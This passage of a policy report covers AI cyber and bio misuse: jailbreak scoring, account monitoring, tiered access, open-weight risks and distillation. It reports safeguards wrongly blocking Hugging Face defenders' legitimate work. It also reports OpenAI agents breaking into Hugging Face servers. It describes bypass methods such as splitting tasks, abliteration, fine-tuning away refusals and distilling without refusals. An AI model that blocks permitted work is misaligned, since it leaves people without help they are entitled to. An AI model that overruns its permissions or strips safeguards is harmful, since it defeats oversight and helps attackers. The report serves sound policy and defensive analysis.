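An attacker who fails with one provider can try another, so FAR.AI argues that the security of all frontier models depends largely on the least protected one. This is right if the models are equally useful for the task. If the least protected model is less capable, the attacker can bypass its safeguards more easily but gets less help from it.

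The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is trying to include this difference in a common rating system for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft that scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability an attacker gains over existing tools, how wide a range of attacks it supports, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The capability score matters most, and it is zero if the attacker could do the same with other available tools, including less protected models. A badly protected model from one company could therefore make a jailbreak of another company's model look less serious. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

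### Reviewing a whole account

Refusals and classifiers mostly judge one exchange at a time. An attacker can exploit this by dividing a task into parts that each have an innocent use. Someone planning to break into a company might ask for help listing the devices on a network, then for an explanation of a software flaw, and later for a program that moves files. The harmful purpose is visible only when the requests are considered together. Network administrators ask for all these things too, so blocking every such request would make the model useless to many honest customers.

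Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that requests that each cover part of a harmful task are hard to identify individually, but that monitoring across a user's requests shows promise. This monitoring can connect the parts of a task and can also catch people while they are still looking for a jailbreak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using a program to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused them. AISI can do this without worrying about a ban, but an ordinary customer who did the same would stand out. An attacker may therefore need more time and more accounts than the laboratory figures suggest.

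Some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on an account's record. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring system considers more of the user's activity. This lets the company respond to the risk without closing the account. Another safeguard combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI's published tests of this safeguard cover self-harm and violence, so they don't show how well it would detect a long hacking or weapons project.

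Serious attackers are rare, so even a good monitor can flag far more honest users than attackers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious harm. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Suspending every flagged account would shut out more than 100 honest users for each attacker. Providers therefore need further checks and human reviewers, which add expense and delay.

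Account monitoring also uses computing power and requires the provider to keep customers' data. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra for outside customers, mainly to detect unauthorised actions by the model, and says that this has a "significant compute cost", though it gives no figure. A provider has no history to review for business customers on a zero-retention service.

An attacker who spreads a task over several companies' models is harder to detect, because no provider sees all the requests. Companies can partly compensate by sharing information. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had voluntarily agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's test,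 was not a member.

Suspension is the last step and the most disruptive. It cuts off an attacker who has put weeks of work into an account, but a wrongly suspended business may lose a tool it depends on. The attacker can also come back under another name, as the operator of the biology platform in the previous section did within days. Suspension therefore works best when the provider can also find and close the attacker's other means of access.

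### Giving the strongest capabilities to approved users

A model that finds a flaw in software can help the software's owner repair it or help an attacker break in. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by giving security specialists access to capabilities that they withhold from the general public. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are meant to help trusted specialists find and repair flaws faster and to improve the tools for responding to attacks. The programs also make advanced models available to people protecting critical infrastructure.

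OpenAI's Daybreak programme follows the same approach with Astra. At launch, OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and then extend this access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Other customers get a version with tighter limits. OpenAI measured Astra's published hacking results with Daybreak Blue access, so they show what approved users can do, rather than what the public version normally allows.

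Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and is sold to general customers, while Mythos 5 has lighter safeguards and is limited to a more restricted group. FAR.AI's good result for Fable 5 therefore may not hold for Mythos 5, whose security depends more on which customers Anthropic approves. An attacker who took over an approved customer's account would have fewer safeguards to defeat. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google also requires a separate level of access for the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

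Tiered access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. This head start may be very short. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on 7 April 2026. By 30 April, AISI had published an evaluation of GPT-5.5, which performed about as well in AISI's hacking tests and, as The Decoder points out, was already available in ChatGPT. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, which OpenAI had updated after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but AISI could not confirm how effective the final version was. Three weeks would be enough to repair some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install updates.

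### The US government's part

Until 2026, US developers mostly decided for themselves when a model was safe enough to release and who could use it. In June, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security, and a framework for testing models before release followed in August. The administration had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

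Conner calls the framework de facto licensing, which suggests that developers may need the government's approval in practice, whatever the framework's formal status. It is unclear which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on such sharing could affect AISI, which tested GPT-5.6 before its launch. Officials might also use such a system to decide which customers get access to a restricted model. While the text is secret, outsiders can't tell what standard a customer would have to meet or how to challenge a refusal.

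AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes how the government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of a single alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyber tasks. The shutdown was temporary, since FAR.AI was able to test the model in mid-July. Few models could stay on the market if officials applied the same standard to all of them, because AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Officials would have a better basis for such decisions if they considered how much extra help a jailbreak gives an attacker and how quickly the developer can fix it. AI Frontiers argues for proper channels for researchers to report such weaknesses.

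### When safeguards stop defenders

Security specialists often need to do the same things as attackers. To understand how someone broke into a network, they may have to take apart the attacker's program and work out which flaw it used. A classifier given only these steps is unlikely to distinguish an investigation from an attack.

In July 2026, safeguards on closed models hindered an investigation at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into its servers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face's staff tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the safeguards misclassified their reverse engineering as an attempt to exploit a flaw and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead.

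More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued more generally in a letter the same month that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The Hugging Face case supports them on one important point, because the safeguards obstructed the victim of an attack when it urgently needed help. The case doesn't show how often this happens, or how much better the investigation would have gone with the closed models.

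OpenAI acknowledges that its own safeguards have this effect. It expected Astra to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that the checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. They may also interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

Verified access is, in principle, a good answer to the Hugging Face problem. If a provider can't tell from a request whether the user is an attacker or a defender, it can check who the user is and what systems they are responsible for. It can then relax the safeguards for that user while continuing to monitor the account. This would let defenders use the strongest models without giving everyone else the same freedom.

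In practice, the provider has to approve the defender before an attack or be able to do so within hours. A large technology company can apply in advance and assign staff to manage its access. Meserole warns that AI-assisted attacks especially endanger small, poorly funded organisations in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Many may not know they need special access until they are dealing with a break-in.

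## Open-weight models: misuse after release and what can limit it

The controls described so far depend on the provider running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without account checks, monitoring or the risk of a ban. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skill. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of that skill. The months since then have provided the first real evidence on whether such a release leads to the harm some people predicted.

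### What the developer gives up

Z.ai and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, jointly wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that after release, the developer can no longer monitor its users or repair the model for everyone at once. The developer can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, and an attacker has every reason to keep the old one.

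An attacker with a private copy can also take as long as they like over a jailbreak, because nobody is counting the failed attempts.

Developers can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but they have little power to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models. People in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

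### Removing the safeguards

Refusal training stays with the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning the model or editing the weights directly. Direct editing is called "abliteration". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic used abliteration to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

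Most attackers would not have to strip a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can do it and share the result for everyone else to download. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The number of search results doesn't show how many people use such models or how many of the models are capable enough to be dangerous.

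Attackers hardly need to remove the safeguards from some open-weight models. In FAR.AI's test, low-skilled attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards almost every time without changing the weights. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the testers simply asked again. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards blocked neither the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) nor offensive hacking operations.

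Mindgard spent a week on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, and got it to produce instructions for bombs and nerve agents. CBS News mentions no check on whether the instructions were correct. This matters because models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences in the laboratory trial described earlier.

Users can even weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service may therefore unknowingly run a less safe model than the one it downloaded.

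### What still limits an attacker

The largest open-weight models need a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of forty of the largest consumer graphics cards. GLM-5.3 needs less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters for the model Z.ai released, which would take up 160 gigabytes at the same half byte per parameter, or the memory of about five cards. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise.

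An attacker who wants to run a very large open-weight model in secret has to pay for the hardware. Others can rent machines or pay a company that hosts open-weight models. AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a company that hosts an open-weight model can keep logs and ban users, just as Anthropic or OpenAI can.

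Skill is harder to buy. In one of the Anthropic tests that Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. That attention presumably came from experts, who know what to ask for and can recognise when an approach won't work. An attacker also has to find victims, reach their computers and use what they steal. In biology, getting from a good answer to a result is harder still, because the work has to succeed in a laboratory.

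Even an attacker with hardware and skill is limited by what the model can do, and of these three limits, the model's capability is changing fastest.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in hacking, based on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, ranging from problems that a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The other was a group of "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI gives most detail on a range called The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

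AISI then looked for the closed model that performed about as well and compared release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the most capable closed models released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble keeping to a long plan. It also has fewer ranges than short tasks, and treats the range results as weaker evidence.

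CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 independently and also matched it with Opus 4.6 on hacking. On overall ability, CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of about six months. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

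| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | none named; did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
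| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | under 5 months |

AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out. Still, the lag has shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI's internal tests found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For AI in general, UK AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 8 months from external data, while a 2024 report by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, found 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Some open-weight developers may have caught up partly by distilling closed models.

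The lag also varies with the task. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, which was better than GLM-5.2 but below the 76.2% average that The Decoder gives for the leading US models. In November 2026 *Wired* covered a study by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises the results. Vals built two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website. In the other, it had to take over one company's network and use it to reach another's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in a version available only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the objectives overall, and a DeepSeek model 73%. On the harder network, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so an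 attacker could run several DeepSeek attempts for the price of one OpenAI attempt.

None of these ranges and networks is a good guide to how a model would do against a well-defended company. AISI's tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes an attack easier. On the other hand, AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its results probably underestimate them slightly. The results cover only hacking, and AISI specifically warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The lag in dangerous biology could be longer or shorter.

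A closed model's release date may matter less to an attacker than what the public can do with the model. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards. An attacker who lacked approved access and the skill to jailbreak GPT-5.5 may have first gained unrestricted use of similar abilities through GLM-5.3.

### GLM-5.3 and the predictions of disaster

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wrote that the skill had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026) quotes this statement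 and describes a test that Semgrep ran the same day. GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on Semgrep's benchmark of real flaws in open-source code. Semgrep sells security software, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, but the test did not depend on Z.ai's own figures.

Anthropic's results are similar. Besides the ExploitBench comparison, Anthropic had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer when its user opened a malicious page. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues publicly about the risks of open weights, so its results would be weaker evidence without similar findings from others.

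Epoch AI studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer fixing a flaw in its public code and users installing the fix. During this time anyone can read the change and work out what was wrong. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of the Firefox browser and the code changes its developers had published since. The model had to recognise which changes were security fixes, pick useful flaws and build a complete attack. According to the Russian-language report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000. If a victim just visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

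As well as using published fixes, the model had to find a flaw that nobody had made public to escape the "sandbox", the protective layer that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. It found the same flaw each time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so anyone repeating the attack would now need another way out. Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* stresses that Epoch worked in a specially prepared environment and that not every user could reproduce the result.

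The Firefox experiment shows that a freely downloadable model could do serious offensive work within weeks of its release, but only evidence from outside the laboratory can show whether criminals were doing the same.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the security problems of October 2026. So many critical flaws came to light, including ones in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". Reports of hacks also rose, and near the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. He warns that cryptocurrency is a poor indicator of new harm because it has a long history of hacks.

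There is only weak evidence that GLM-5.3's release at the end of August caused the October increase in disclosures. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, often so that the owner could repair it. Security teams had been looking for flaws with Mythos Preview since April, and later with OpenAI's restricted models, so closed models may account for much of the increase. Investigators also would not necessarily know if an attacker had used GLM-5.3 on a private machine, because there would be no provider's log.

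### Would the world have survived an open-weight Mythos?

A few weeks before the worst of October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little seemed to have changed. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He thought events were disproving the prediction that open-weight models would cause substantial new harm.

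Some readers objected that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert responded on 30 October with quotations from the days around Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. Lambert thought the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more reasonable in predicting "chaos", but added that so far it had affected only people who run large digital products.

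By then Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he said he was nervous about it and noted that he is not a security expert. He now thought "fine" was the wrong word for a change that would force the whole software industry to work differently, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still did not expect catastrophe, and used Epoch's Firefox attack to explain why. Besides having a working exploit, the attacker must set up a website and get people to visit it.

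Lambert is right that an attack shutting down hospitals or power grids across a country would be visible whichever model the attackers had used. He knew of no such attack by the end of October, which is evidence against the most extreme predictions, at least for the first two months. It is much weaker evidence against predictions of theft and espionage, which victims may take months to notice.

The comparison with April has a more serious weakness. Between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, defenders had more than four and a half months to use models of this class to find and repair flaws. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #2* (thezvi) for restricting the model because the most important software first needed to be much more secure. An open-weight Mythos would have arrived before this work, much of which was done by the time GLM-5.3 was released.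 A quiet September could therefore mean either that the danger was overstated or that the delay worked as intended.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, offers some support for the view that people overstated Mythos's abilities. In June he told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, and very good at writing working exploits, but "not the unbeatable cyber God" that people made it out to be. If several models could already do much of what Mythos did, releasing its weights would have added less to the danger, and restricting it would have given defenders less time than Anthropic hoped.

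### Testing the model an attacker would make

Nobody can recall a model once it is released, so the best time to find out how it could be misused is before release. The usual tests of the finished model are not enough, because an attacker may train it further. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI did this itself. It fine-tuned one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biological tasks relevant to creating a threat, and another to solve hacking exercises.

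The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The biology version did slightly better than other open-weight models in some tests, but it did not add substantially to what was already available to attackers. OpenAI relied partly on these results when it decided to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but it has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI could only try the training methods and tools it had in 2025, while an attacker could apply better methods and tools to the same weights years later. Second, comparing a new model with existing open-weight models sets a standard that loosens as more capable ones are released. For example, a company deciding whether to release a model today could use GLM-5.3 as its comparison.

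Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. They argue that the level of dangerous ability that triggers extra precautions should be lower for an open-weight model, because the safeguards around a hosted model reduce some of the risk. A developer would then have to withhold the weights of a model that another company could reasonably sell through an API. It is unclear whether Z.ai would accept this for its own most capable models, since it delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by only two weeks.

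### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can restore an ability that refusal training has only suppressed, but it is much less effective at giving a model knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats, then attacked the models by training them on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which attackers could usually defeat within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

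The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker who connects a filtered model to a search tool can get back some of what the filter removed. The researchers also tested only small models. A frontier model reasons much better and might work out more of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it still needs to know.

Filtering training data suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge occupies a fairly narrow part of the scientific literature. A model can explain cell division or help a student with genetics without being trained on detailed work on making a virus spread more easily. Hacking is harder to filter out because finding a flaw in a program requires the same skills that programmers want from a model: understanding how programs work, noticing where one might fail and testing guesses patiently. The title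 of Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 describes the model's hacking skills as "emergent", and the company was surprised by how fast they grew during post-training. A developer could filter out every hacking manual and still produce a model that finds flaws, because it has learned to write good software.

Filtering therefore looks promising for limiting the misuse of open-weight models in biology, but weak against hacking. It depends on the developer choosing to use it before training begins, and it doesn't affect models people have already downloaded.

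### Staged release and rules for platforms

To limit hacking, a developer can at least choose who gets the model first. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for evaluation before releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement within days by publicly warning about such open-weight models.

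Two weeks is too short for many organisations to install fixes, and GLM-5.3 proved good at exploiting this delay. Özcan and colleagues propose a slower release, in which a developer widens access only as it gathers evidence that the model is safe, and may never publish the weights of the most dangerous models. But, as they point out, one developer may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation.

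Platforms that distribute or host open-weight models could add some protection. Hugging Face carried more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, so its rules affect a large part of what people download. It could refuse to list versions of the most capable models that have had their safeguards removed. Companies that run open-weight models for customers could go further and use the same classifiers, account reviews and bans as the better-protected closed providers.

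Such rules would mostly affect people who want convenience, and the least skilled attackers are the most likely to depend on an easy download or a cheap hosted service. A determined group could still get a stripped model from another website or make its own, and run it on private machines, but determined people can also get around many other controls that are worth having. A ban on stripped models would also hinder some research into how safeguards fail, because that work requires access to the weights. A platform could address this by letting verified researchers download the models it withholds from the public.

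### What governments can restrict

US export law has so far treated published weights more leniently than closed ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule did not cover published weights because "published" software and technology fall outside US export regulations. The Commerce Department judged at the time that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

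In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against hosted models instead. Its directive required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, which was the temporary shutdown described in the previous section. The episode shows that a government has much more power over a hosted model than over a published one. A similar directive to Z.ai could not have switched off GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded it.

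Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only if they apply to developers that have not yet published their weights or to something scarcer than a file, such as chips. Banning the export of weights that are already public would not stop their spread. A US rule on publication would also not bind the companies that matter most here, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, because they are all Chinese.

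The European Union relies on advice to developers. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. As Özcan and colleagues describe, the Code recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It therefore encourages developers to add safeguards beforehand, document the model clearly and tell the companies that build on it about the risks.

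Much of the AI industry wants governments to go no further than this. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let outsiders examine how they behave, and help people find and fix flaws. AISI, which doesn't sell AI products, also points out that an organisation can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, and that no provider can change or withdraw it. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its own safety research.

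Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply questioning the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite at least as likely. Mowshowitz went further and argued that nothing could make frontier open-weight models safe. He also discussed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte had introduced to regulate frontier developers. Some of the bill's critics feared that a regulator could later tighten its thresholds and so "kill open source". Mowshowitz replied in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any model, whatever the government learns about it.

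That is logically sound, but it leaves open where the limit should be. Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to publishing a small translation model, and a rule that applied only to a handful of the most capable models each year would preserve the benefits AISI lists. The hard cases are models like GLM-5.3, which help defenders for the same reasons they help attackers. A US ban on publishing such models would stop American companies while Chinese companies continued to publish theirs. A limit would need Chinese cooperation to have much effect. Z.ai's short delay and its part in writing a risk framework suggest that some cooperation may be possible.

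### Using the time before release

AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare, and some evidence suggests that they use it. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study comparing 13 large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The US firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, and they may have improved their security faster than others even without early access.

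The next models to prepare for include two that already exist, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both were tested on a simulated network that AISI had hardened with help from a US security company, and they took over the protected research systems in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had turned the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made the start of the attack easier than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

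GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that past results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the latest jumps in ability, so these dates are useful for planning but are not a forecast.

Finding flaws sooner helps only if the fixes reach users in time. Epoch recommends that software developers shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. For Firefox, that delay has to be shorter than the 12 to 48 hours GLM-5.3 took to build an attack.

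## Copying a deployed model: distillation and stolen weights

Even if a developer never publishes a model's weights, others can use the model to build a private one of their own. A rival can train another model on its answers to a large number of questions, which is called distillation, or a thief can take the weights. Distillation produces only a partial copy, while stealing the weights gives the thief the full model. Distillation is much better documented than theft because it leaves millions of requests in the provider's records.

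### How distillation works

Training teaches a language model to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next in a text. In distillation, that text comes from a stronger model. The developer of the student collects a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher, saves the replies and discards the poor ones. The student, which has usually been through pre-training already, then trains on the rest. If x is a question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the successive tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces this quantity:

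Loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at questions that nobody asked the teacher. A company distilling its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Outsiders normally see only the finished text, which contains less information, so they need more examples.

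Distillation can require only modest amounts of data. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with a smaller OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

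A teacher model can also help train a student through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task repeatedly and training favours the attempts that score well. The developer needs a supply of tasks and a way to score the attempts, and a strong model can provide both.

### What the student learns and what it misses

Distillation works well for skills that a teacher model can demonstrate in writing, such as coding, using software tools and solving problems step by step. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could produce large gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than real copiers had collected. The most valuable material is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, because it shows how to break down a hard problem and recover from a mistake, while the answer alone may be a single number.

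The student model learns much less about anything the questions did not cover. According to Khaleej Times, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, though it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that is cheaper to run. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would have to wait for other companies' breakthroughs.

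The student also need not inherit the teacher's refusals. The copier never gets the provider's classifiers, and the student would learn to refuse as the teacher does only if the copier kept examples of refusals in the training data. Someone who wants a more capable model has little reason to keep them. The copier can also use the teacher to train the student with a different set of restrictions. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek did this when it had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Whether to add safeguards against hacking or weapons work afterwards is up to the developer.

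Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on even harmless-looking outputs from a well-protected model can increase the open model's ability to do harm. Blocking dangerous answers therefore does not fully solve the problem.

### The campaigns against Claude

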